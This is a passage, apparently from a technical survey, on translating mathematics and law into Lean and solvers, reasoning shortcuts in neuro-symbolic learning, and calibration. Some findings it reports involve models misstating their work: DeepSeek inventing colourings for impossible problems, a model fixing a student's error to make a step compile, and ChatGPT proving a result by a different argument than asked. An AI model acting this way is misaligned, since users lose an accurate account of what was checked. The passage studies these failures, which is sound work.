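Mohammad and Sheikh call such changes of meaning semantic drift. In a pilot study of one translation system, they found drift in 19 per cent of its formalisations of graduate-level analysis and in 19.4 per cent of a separate sample of statements from several fields of mathematics. Two experts independently judged the translations in the second sample. Other models may do better or worse.

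They also compared ways of detecting drift on statements they had deliberately altered, allowing each method to raise a false alarm on about 3 per cent of the faithful ones. Checking that the statement was well formed caught 11 per cent of the altered statements, and trying to prove it caught 41 per cent. Translating it back into English and comparing the two texts caught 59 per cent, and asking a strong language model to judge it caught 63 per cent.

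Their own method caught 90 per cent. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should follow from the original or should imply it, and Lean tests whether the formal version has the same logical relations to them. One formal version of "a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous on that interval" left out the word "closed". A probe using the function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1, which is continuous but not uniformly continuous, exposed the error. When the system used the probes to choose among four candidate translations and to prompt for corrections, its drift rate fell from 19.4 to 10.3 per cent.

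The method depends on having the right probes. For example, it examined the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. The formal version replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses, and every probe gave the expected result. The monoid version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference in convention. A counterexample maps 0 to 0 and every positive whole number to 1, with addition as the operation on the inputs and "take the larger" on the outputs. This map is a homomorphism and only 0 maps to 0, but 1 and 2 both map to 1. A separate test that compares the types in the two statements did flag the mismatch.

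### Repairing a translation from solver feedback

A result of "no solution" may mean that the model mistranslated the problem or that the problem is impossible, as the retry rule in the farm-puzzle program showed. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested the effect of giving the model better information about the conflict.

Sarkar's system has the model write its constraints in Answer Set Programming, a language for stating choices and forbidden combinations. If the solver finds no solution, the system tries removing each constraint in turn and discards it if the remaining ones still conflict. The constraints left at the end form a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set that cannot all hold at once but would become satisfiable if any one were dropped. The system shows this set to the model and asks whether one of the constraints misstates the problem or the problem itself is impossible.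 It computes the core from the model's own program, so the feedback does not reveal the right answer.

One test problem is to colour four points with three colours, where every point is connected to every other and connected points must have different colours. This is impossible because the four points need four colours. When the system reported to DeepSeek-V3.2 only that there was no solution, the model weakened the rule about connected points and returned a colouring with two connected points in the same colour. When the system named that rule as the conflict, the model kept it, and the system correctly reported that no colouring exists. Over 14 impossible problems, DeepSeek invented a solution 11 times after the bare message and once after a message that named the conflicting rules.

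The kind of feedback made little difference for Gemma 4, the stronger of the two models. Its accuracy on 77 problems was 84.4 per cent (65 problems) without repair, 88.3 per cent with the bare message and 89.6 per cent (69 problems) with the core. Without repair, Gemma solved every problem in six of the seven types but none of the 12 scheduling problems. Repair with the core let it solve four of those. Scheduling needs counting constraints, such as "at least two workers on every shift", and Gemma often got these wrong.

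Gemma solved 76 of the 77 problems, including all the schedules, when it reasoned in prose without a solver. For problems this small, the solver adds only proof that a solution is optimal or that none exists, and that proof covers only the program the model wrote. Sarkar points out that if the model forgets a constraint, the solver usually still finds a solution, so the repair loop never starts.

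### Limiting what the model may assert

A model can also make a solver's proof circular by writing the conclusion into the premises. If a legal rule makes a contract void when one party was under age, a model that has already produced the answer "void" might list "the contract is void" as a fact. The solver would then return it as a proven result.

CPUNeSy, the system from Li, Qiu and colleagues, separates statements that the source text can supply from those that only a rule can produce. For example, the model may add the fact that a party was under age, but a filter rejects any attempt to add the conclusion that the contract is void. The system also translates each question twice and withholds its answer if the two results differ. For contracts, it calls the model again to check each fact against the source.

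These controls did little to improve accuracy. On 240 legal questions that needed two to four steps of reasoning, the best purely neural method got 87.9 per cent right. A solver with a single unchecked translation got 98.8 per cent, and the version with restricted facts and two agreeing translations got 97.1 per cent. That version withheld seven answers and got the other 233 right. Here the restriction on facts was only an instruction in the prompt. Li, Qiu and colleagues later tested the filter itself by replaying recorded translations with forbidden facts added.

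On ContractNLI with DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers remained after two translations were required to agree. Checking the translations against the source then withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, the check withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The checking model may misread a clause in the same way as the translating model, and two translations that share a misreading also agree. Another option is to withhold translations in which the model has little confidence, but this helps only if that confidence is well calibrated.

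### When repair corrects the user's mistake

Some users want a formal tool to find the mistakes in their own reasoning. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write proofs in ordinary language, translates each step into Lean, checks it and reports back in ordinary language. In a study of 23 linear algebra students, experts compared each step with its Lean version. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 per cent) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19 per cent).

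One of the two main causes of unfaithful translation was the loop that sends compiler errors back to the model. A student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices of incompatible sizes. Such a product cannot be stated in Lean, so the translation fails to compile. The model then has to retry until it compiles, and the easiest fix is to add the missing transpose. Guo and colleagues traced 12 unfaithful steps to small errors of this kind, although the model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. The other main cause was vague or ambiguous wording, which the model turned into a stronger claim than the student had meant.

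LeanSide shows students what it checked so that they can catch mistranslations. A separate call to a language model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary language without seeing the student's text, so it cannot copy the student's wording. Students agreed with the experts on 83 per cent of the steps that were translated unfaithfully, which suggests that people can often spot a changed meaning if the system shows it to them.

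A whole proof can also change in translation. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The AI starts with a theorem already stated correctly in Lean and a proof in prose. It writes a Lean proof using the prose as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the prose proof is wrong, the AI can finish only by finding a different one, and nothing in the loop tests whether the Lean proof follows the prose argument.

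They demonstrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the claim that p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1. The claim is true because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that uses the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) = 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was right.

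### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become singular in finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a prose paper and a Lean version, and according to Quanta Magazine the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the formalisation and verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

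Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6 in the paper, which concerns a function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) and an operator N that takes the derivative in a fixed direction. N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F and its derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives. If ‖G‖ₘ is the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m takes, the two versions are:

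Prose: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C′ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean version is weaker because it requires one more bounded derivative of F. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Taking m derivatives multiplies the wave for k by up to |k|ᵐ, and undoing N adds another factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾, which leaves |k|⁻³ after these multiplications. The sum over all k then converges, because in two dimensions any power below −2 is enough. The Lean proof relies on a general result that leaves |k|⁻⁴, so it needs the extra derivative.

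The prose calculation looks sound, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong. F is smooth, so its fifth derivative always exists, and the Lean proof reaches its conclusion with the weaker bound. But the mismatch means that Lean never checked the inequality printed in the paper. In another example, the Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure contains an additional quantity and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues already suspected both passages when they asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the prose with the code, and they also checked the code by hand. They warn that there may be other mismatches.

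If the final Lean statement is faithful, the theorem is proved whatever the prose contains, because Lean verifies every step from the axioms to that statement. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. The code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* is described only as formalisations of the paper's "results", which is a weaker claim than a line-by-line check of its arguments.

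A Lean proof greatly reduces how much people need to check. The main result in OpenAI's code is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and forces for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A specialist has to read the Lean version of that sentence and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. The longer the proof, the more checking this avoids. Anthropic's recent Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement of the theorem takes only one line.

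The prose proof still needs ordinary refereeing, because mathematicians read proofs for their ideas and reuse their intermediate results. Someone who cites the four-derivative bound in another paper relies on a line that no computer has checked.

Even a short formal statement of a problem can be wrong. Before OpenAI's announcement, a man claimed a Navier–Stokes proof that used an earlier Lean statement of the problem. In the Lean community's chat archive (2026), one participant recalled that AI had written most of that code, asked whether experts had checked it, and judged the statement wrong.

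Lean's conventions can also hide an error. Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, it always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so no such n exists and r is undefined. But the Lean function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so r equals 1 in the translation and Lean accepts the remark as proved.

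They prove that no program can decide in general whether such a definition makes sense, even if it could tell whether any given program ever stops (the halting problem). The result concerns a family of constructed worst cases, so it does not show how often real texts cause trouble. A person following a fixed procedure would face the same limit.

### Translating whole textbooks

Checking one short statement works when a project has one main theorem, but a textbook has hundreds of definitions and theorems that all need to be right. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations in about 500,000 lines of code.

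According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users who read the code disagreed. Meta's paper stated that the system had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy looked through them and found none without a fatal error. Brian Nugent examined the book on algebraic geometry, where the system had reportedly proved about 60 per cent of the material. The proved part appeared to be exactly what was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. These are the opinions of individual experts on particular books, and nobody seems to have audited all 26.

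Meta had checked for faithfulness mostly with other AI models, and those checks missed the errors. Such errors spread more easily in a library than in a single proof, because any later theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits its wrong meaning.

### Translating there and back

It is hard to compare a formula with a sentence, because no program can decide whether the two have the same meaning. Translating the formula back into prose only moves the difficulty, as Bastounis and colleagues object, since somebody must then check the second translation too. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, go one step further, so that a solver can make the comparison:

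1. A language model translates a rule into logic.
2. A fresh call to the model, which sees only the logic, translates it back into English.
3. Another fresh call translates that English into logic again.
4. A solver searches for any situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, a language model judges which translation first changed the meaning. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones and compares again, up to three times.

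Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. To check whether agreement between the formulas showed that the rule's meaning was preserved, they had a separate, smaller model compare the original rule with the English from step 2. They counted a rule as drifted if that model found the two texts contradictory or unrelated.

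| Rules | Model | Formulas agree before repair | Formulas agree after repair | Drift where they agree | Drift where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules whose formulas disagreed after repair were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to have drifted as those that passed, so the check gives some evidence of faithfulness. It is far from a guarantee, because 9 to 24 per cent of the rules that passed had also drifted. The drift figures are rough, since the smaller model was not built for legal text and tends to compare two passages by how many words they share.

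A higher rate of agreement does not always mean better translations. Amrollahi and colleagues compared targeted repair with repairing a randomly chosen step and with regenerating everything from the start. With Claude on the wildlife rules, targeted repair brought 66 rules into agreement, compared with 60 for random repair and 63 for regeneration. Multiplying out the drift rates gives about 21 drifted rules for targeted repair, 21 for random repair and 20 for regeneration, so targeted repair produced more agreement but no less drift. On the traffic rules, targeted repair did reduce drift, with about 15 drifted rules out of 150, compared with 24 for random repair and 23 for regeneration.

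Two formulas can agree and both be wrong. For example, if the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too. The formulas can also disagree when the first is right, because the error may lie in a later translation. Repair therefore depends on finding the step that caused the error. GPT attributed the error to the first translation in 83 per cent of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97 per cent for wildlife rules, mainly because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT still did everything else, agreement rose from 82.7 to 90.7 per cent on traffic rules and from 78.9 to 94.7 per cent on wildlife rules.

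No method of repair worked on 26 of the rules. For some, the fixed vocabulary of nearly 200 terms lacked a word that the rule needed. Others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else. Exceptions caused errors when the English version restated them as separate rules, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning. The system also translates each rule separately, so it cannot use definitions from other sections of the law.

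## Logical rules over learned concepts

When the input is a picture rather than a sentence, a neural network reports which concepts are present, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed rules derive the answer from them. As in a bad translation, the symbols can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. The fault often comes from training labels that don't define the concepts. Engineers usually label only the final answers, because recording whether a car should stop takes much less work than marking every pedestrian and traffic light.

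### From image to answer

DeepProbLog, the logic programming language whose basic facts can come from a network, is the best-known system of this kind. For an image x, the network gives a probability to every possible assignment c of values to the concepts. The probability of an answer y is the total probability of the assignments from which the rules derive it:

p(y | x) = sum over all c of p(c | x) × [the rules derive y from c]

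The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and must otherwise drive on. For one dashcam image, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. If the two are independent, the probabilities of the four assignments are:

- red light and pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
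- pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- neither: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

The first three assignments lead to "stop", so its probability is 0.92. If "stop" is the correct answer, training adjusts the network to raise that probability toward 1. The increase can come from any of the three assignments.

Even with only 20 yes/no concepts, the sum has over a million terms, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact circuit that computes it faster. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, compares this design with three others. Semantic Loss uses the rules only as a penalty during training, so it cannot guarantee that later answers obey them. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Abductive Learning starts from the correct answer, finds the concept values that would explain it and are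 closest to the network's guess, and trains the network on those values. All four designs can learn wrong concepts in the same way.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Let g be the true concepts in an image and β(g) the answer that the rules derive from them. Let α be the relabelling that turns the true concepts into those the network reports. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity (it changes at least one assignment) and

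β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The network then gets every training answer right, so its training score cannot reveal the problem.

One example uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network classifies two images separately, the rule adds the results, and the training labels give only the sum. Marconato and colleagues imagine a training set with two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could learn to classify 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would then compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, getting both sums right despite misclassifying all four digits. Given the new pair 4 and 2, it would answer 7 instead of 6.

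More data can prevent this. If the training set also contains 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the first sum forces the network to report 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine 4, 3 and 2. With all pairs of digits in the data, addition has no shortcuts, as long as the same network classifies each image separately. A network that processes both images together could still report the right digits in the wrong order or, in an example from *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), report 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10.

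For the driving rule, even complete data would not rule out a network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. Such a network gives the right answer in every possible situation, because both a pedestrian and a red light mean "stop".

The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network with a different rule. Marra and colleagues give the example of an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows what happens when an ordinary car and an ambulance both use the network that swaps the two concepts.

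| On the road | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stops | Drives on | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stops | Stops | Drive on |
| Both | Both | Stops | Stops | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Drives on | Drives on | Drive on |

The ordinary car acts correctly every time, but the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives at a pedestrian, even though the new rule is correct and the deduction from it is exact.

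The same failure can occur when the rule stays the same but familiar concepts appear in new combinations. The training data of the MNIST-Half benchmark contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) found that DeepProbLog answered 98 per cent of these sums correctly but identified only 43 per cent of the concepts correctly. It answered 6 per cent of other sums of the same digits correctly.

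Shortcuts do no harm if the rules and the kind of data stay the same and only the answers matter. But a shortcut also makes explanations wrong, because a car that stopped for a pedestrian would report a red light as the reason. It can make the results of formal verification misleading too, since a tool might prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, although that concept responds to red lights.

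### What causes shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rules, the training data, the training objective and the range of functions the network can learn.

A network can learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers when a rule maps many assignments of concept values to the same answer. With two concepts a and b, each worth 0 or 1, the rule y = 2a + b gives a different answer for each of the four assignments, so the answer determines the concepts. The rule "a or b" gives the same answer for three of them. If M assignments share an answer, a sufficiently flexible network can relabel them in Mᴹ ways without changing the answer. For "pedestrian or red light", that makes 3³ = 27 relabellings, of which 26 are shortcuts, meaning they get at least one assignment wrong. If the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only on a green light with no pedestrian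 or red light, seven of the eight assignments mean "stop" and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, tested whether trained networks make mistakes where the rules allow them. In 40,000 evaluations of models trained on MNIST arithmetic, 94 had wrong digits but the right answer, and all 94 involved multiplying by zero. Since 0 × 3 and 0 × 8 are equal, misreading the 3 as an 8 doesn't change the answer. When Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all such errors involved multiplying by 7. There were about 9.4 of these errors per training run, compared with 6.2 expected from the models' ordinary misreadings, so training seems to have added some.

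The training objective usually rewards only correct answers. When the rules provide most of the supervision, a network can satisfy them trivially, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian never breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

### The independence assumption

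Most of these systems assume that the concepts are independent once the image is known, as in the calculation with 0.9 and 0.2 above:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₖ | x)

This makes the sum much easier to compute, but it also prevents a network from expressing some kinds of doubt. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with pairs of images, each showing 0 or 1. Under the XOR rule, the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same, so a network that swaps 0 and 1 everywhere still gets every answer right. A model that assumes independence learned to answer correctly in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it had learned the swapped digits with high confidence.

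The training data fit both readings equally well. Given images of a 0 and a 1, a network that reflected this would assign probability 0.5 to (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). If the network treats the digits as independent, however, each digit would have a probability of 0.5 of being 1, and each of the four combinations would have probability 0.25. Half of the total would then fall on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which give the wrong answer. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty in one of the two readings.

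A model with one output for each of the four combinations can represent the even split. When van Krieken and colleagues trained such a model, it learned the split only with an objective that spreads probability evenly over all combinations consistent with the answer. The usual objective tends to push even this kind of model towards certainty.

Faronius and Dos Martires argued that earlier criticism of the independence assumption relied on unusual cases. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the problem used to make that argument has no shortcuts, so it could not reveal the assumption's weakness. They concede that programmers can express dependence in languages such as DeepProbLog by adding random variables, but say that people rarely do so in benchmarks.

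### BEARS and later attempts to measure doubt

If the data cannot settle what a concept means, the system can at least report low confidence in it. This was the aim of BEARS, which Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced. It trains several concept networks one after another and averages their concept probabilities. Each new network maximises

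log-probability of the correct answers + γ₁ × difference from the ensemble's average + γ₂ × entropy of its own concepts

where the weights γ₁ and γ₂ are settings that the engineer chooses. The second term rewards a network for interpreting the concepts differently from the others, and the third rewards it for spreading its probability. One network might report both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might report both as "pedestrian". Their average is uncertain about these two concepts but remains confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Even if each network treats the concepts as independent, the average need not. For the XOR problem, averaging a correct network and a swapped one gives exactly the even split.

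The BEARS team tested the method on four datasets: MNIST-Half; MNIST-Even-Odd, a similar set in which the data leave every digit ambiguous; Kandinsky, a set of patterns of coloured shapes; and BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images labelled with the actions a driver may safely take. On MNIST-Half, BEARS cut DeepProbLog's expected calibration error (ECE) on concepts from 69 to 37 per cent for sums in the training data, and from 87 to 38 per cent for sums absent from it. The best general-purpose calibration method for DeepProbLog, an ordinary ensemble, reduced the 87 per cent only to 77. On BDD-OIA, BEARS cut the error for all concepts taken together from 84 to 58 per cent.

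BEARS increases training time in proportion to the number of networks, typically five to ten. On MNIST-Half, it raised the calibration error of DeepProbLog's final answers from 2 to 9 per cent for sums in the training data. It also does not correct the concepts. When van Krieken and colleagues later reran the comparison, concept accuracy on the unfamiliar sums was 39 per cent both with and without BEARS.

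Their own method trains a single diffusion model instead of an ensemble. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, each of which can take account of the concepts already revealed. Because the concepts are independent within each step, though not overall, the method can still use the fast calculations that rely on independence. The table shows their results for concept ECE, where lower is better.

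| Dataset | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, sums as in training | 69.4% | 36.8% | 4.6% |
| MNIST-Half, other sums | 86.7% | 37.9% | 11.2% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, sums as in training | 81.0% | 28.8% | 2.6% |
| BDD-OIA | 38.9% | 16.0% | 18.9% |

The MNIST results are for the better of two versions of the diffusion model. That version also identified more concepts correctly. On the unfamiliar MNIST-Half sums, it got 62 per cent of the concepts and 28 per cent of the answers right. Most answers were still wrong, but the confidence scores reflected this much better.

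On BDD-OIA, the only real-world dataset in the table, BEARS remained slightly better calibrated. The BDD-OIA figures can't be compared with those from the original BEARS experiments, where DeepProbLog alone had an error of 84 per cent rather than 39 per cent. Good calibration of the concepts is also not enough for a user to judge how far to trust an answer that depends on several of them.

### When the rules fix the meanings

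*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question of whether rules and training examples fix the meanings of learned concepts as a constraint problem that a solver can check before training. Each thing the network must recognise is a variable, each concept label is a possible value, and each rule or training example is a constraint. The meanings are fixed exactly when only one assignment of labels satisfies every constraint.

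For MNIST-Half, let a₀ to a₄ be the labels that the network gives to images of the digits 0 to 4. The constraints are:

a₀ + a₀ = 0
a₀ + a₁ = 1
a₂ + a₃ = 5
a₂ + a₄ = 6

The first two force a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1. The other two have three solutions for (a₂, a₃, a₄), the intended (2, 3, 4) and the wrong (3, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2). Both wrong solutions use some label twice. Requiring the network to use each label exactly once would leave only the intended solution, but ordinary training does not impose this condition.

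A quick test of whether rules fix the meanings of labels is to swap two labels in a valid assignment. If the result is also valid, the meanings are not fixed. If every swap breaks a rule, the meanings may still not be fixed. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three variables in which each label must be one more than the one before, with 0 following 2. The valid assignments are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but replacing each label with the next produces another valid assignment.

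When the same network classifies several items separately, the meanings of the learned concepts are fixed if the rules give a different answer for each value that all the items can share, and the training data include these cases. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but XOR does not because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding uniqueness is coNP-complete in general, so probably no method is fast in every case. Their solver still took about half a second or less on eight benchmarks with up to 21 variables. All eight had shortcuts when the network could reuse labels. XOR had one, and four others, including both driving benchmarks, had at least 10,000, the limit at which the solver stopped counting. Requiring each label to occur exactly once removed all shortcuts from only two benchmarks, MNIST-Half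 and MNIST-Math. The solver used only a few synthetic examples for the driving benchmarks, so a full training set might rule out some of the relabellings it found.

Xu objects that the one-to-one condition has no natural meaning for a driving system with 20 yes/no detectors. Takemura and colleagues also define symmetries between solutions by applying one relabelling to all the variables, which assumes that the variables share a set of values, but colours and shapes do not. On CLE4EVR, a benchmark of rendered objects, forcing them into one set makes 91 per cent of the pairs of solutions look unrelated. When Xu lets each variable have its own relabelling, every pair is related. A team that applied the original definition to concepts with different sets of values could therefore misjudge why its rules are ambiguous.

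### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If the rules leave several readings open, a few well-chosen labels may be enough. Takemura and colleagues give an example with two pairs of variables, where each pair must add up to 3. The rules allow eight one-to-one solutions, but labeling one variable in each pair leaves only the right one. Loose rules, such as those for driving, narrow the readings much less. For the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the automatic repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 variables one by one.

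Fixing a meaning in a constraint problem is also easier than teaching it to a network. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labelled examples of every combination of concepts, because it could learn the labelled combinations correctly and get the others wrong. Other AI models can supply labels cheaply, but they make mistakes.

A system that can identify which concepts are uncertain can request labels for those first. In the BEARS experiment on Kandinsky, which started with ten labelled red squares, DeepProbLog reached more than 90 per cent concept accuracy after 50 requests when BEARS chose what to label. Accuracy levelled off at around 75 per cent when the choice was random or based on DeepProbLog's own uncertainty. Another way to save labels is to give the network a few typical examples of each concept and classify images by their similarity to these. This works if images of the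 same concept form clear groups, which is more likely for digits than for street scenes.

Training on several tasks at once can also remove shortcuts, depending on the tasks. Take the toy training set of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and suppose the system must also learn whether the first digit is larger. The original shortcut then fails, because it turns 3 and 2 into 1 and 4, but another remains, which reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Using the product as the second task instead also leaves a shortcut, although Marconato and colleagues suggest it and say that it removes them all. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both the sums and the products right. Training on all three tasks leaves only the correct digits. Each task needs its own labels, and it may be hard to find one that separates the concepts in question.

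Other remedies need no extra labels, but they work only against some shortcuts:

- **Editing the rules.** A rule that red and green lights never occur together helps to separate red lights from pedestrians. It takes expertise to find such rules, and for addition there is nothing to edit.
- **Reconstructing the image.** If the system must also redraw its input from the concepts, it cannot give two different digits the same label. It can still swap them, and redrawing a whole street scene is very hard.
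- **Processing objects separately.** This prevents the network from mixing up the concepts of different objects. In photographs, another program has to find the objects first, and it may make errors.
- **Richer joint distributions.** Ensembles and diffusion models mainly expose shortcuts instead of removing them, and they need more computation. The diffusion model is also limited to problems whose rules compile into an efficient circuit or whose answers split into separate parts.

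According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, no remedy tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, removed all its shortcuts. For such tasks, they advise focusing labels on the distinctions that matter most for safety, such as pedestrians versus red lights. Which distinctions matter depends on the rules, so a team that moves a driving network to an ambulance has to check the network's concepts again.

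## Calibration across the layers

Suppose a system reads ten facts from a contract, such as the parties' names and the date of signature, and a rule declares the contract valid only if all ten hold. Even if the network that extracts the facts is perfectly calibrated and gives each one a confidence of 95 per cent, how often the conclusion is right still depends on whether the errors fall on the same contracts.

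### From ten facts to one conclusion

If the errors are independent, all ten facts are right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Without that assumption, the probability can lie anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. It can't exceed 95 per cent, because all ten facts are right only when the first one is. For the lower limit, consider the probability that at least one fact is wrong. This is at most the sum of the ten separate error probabilities, since the sum counts a contract with two errors twice. The sum is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so all ten facts are right at least half the time. For facts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the same argument gives:

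1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ probability that all hold ≤ smallest of p₁ … pₙ

Both extremes can occur. Suppose five contracts in 100 are illegible scans, and the network gets all ten facts wrong in those five and none wrong elsewhere. All ten facts are then right in 95 contracts. Now suppose instead that the network makes one error in each of 50 contracts, and that each of the ten facts is wrong in five of them. All ten are then right in only 50 contracts. A calibration test on single facts gives the same perfect score in both cases, because each fact is right in 95 of the 100 contracts.

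The range widens as the rule gets longer. With twenty such facts, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is still 95 per cent.

If a rule needs only one of several facts, the probability of its conclusion is at least that of the most probable fact and at most the sum of all their probabilities, or 1 if the sum is larger. In the dashcam example, the network gave "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and the independence assumption turned these into 0.92 for "stop". Without the assumption, any value from 0.9 to 1 is possible.

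An engineer who doesn't know how the errors coincide can still guarantee that the contract rule's conclusion is at least 95 per cent likely to be correct by requiring at least 99.5 per cent for each of its ten facts, because ten error probabilities of 0.5 per cent add up to 5 per cent. But the system will then reject many correct facts.

Ensembles such as BEARS can represent some of the dependence between concepts, but a hybrid system loses this information if the interface passes on a single confidence for each fact. An ordinary logic solver accepts no confidences, so the code in front of it usually turns every fact above some cut-off into "true". Facts at 95 and 99.9 per cent confidence are then identical in the solver's input. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty passes between the parts of a system built on language models,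 its stored state and the people who use it. The paper warns that early errors can compound in ways that are hard to detect.

### What a solver's verdict is worth

When a language model translates a question and a sound solver answers it, all the uncertainty comes from the translation. Let f be the share of translations that are faithful, and let r be the chance that an unfaithful translation happens to give the right answer. Then:

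accuracy = f + (1 − f) × r

For yes/no questions, a simple assumption is that unfaithful translations lead to the right answer half the time, so r = 0.5. If 80 per cent of the translations are faithful, the system is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent are faithful, it is right 70 per cent of the time. In both systems the solver prints only "proved" or "refuted", with no probability attached, so somebody who sees only the verdicts can't tell the two systems apart.

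The value of r depends on the task. When the answer is a number, as in the farm puzzle, an unfaithful translation almost never gives the right answer by luck, so r is close to 0 and accuracy is close to f.

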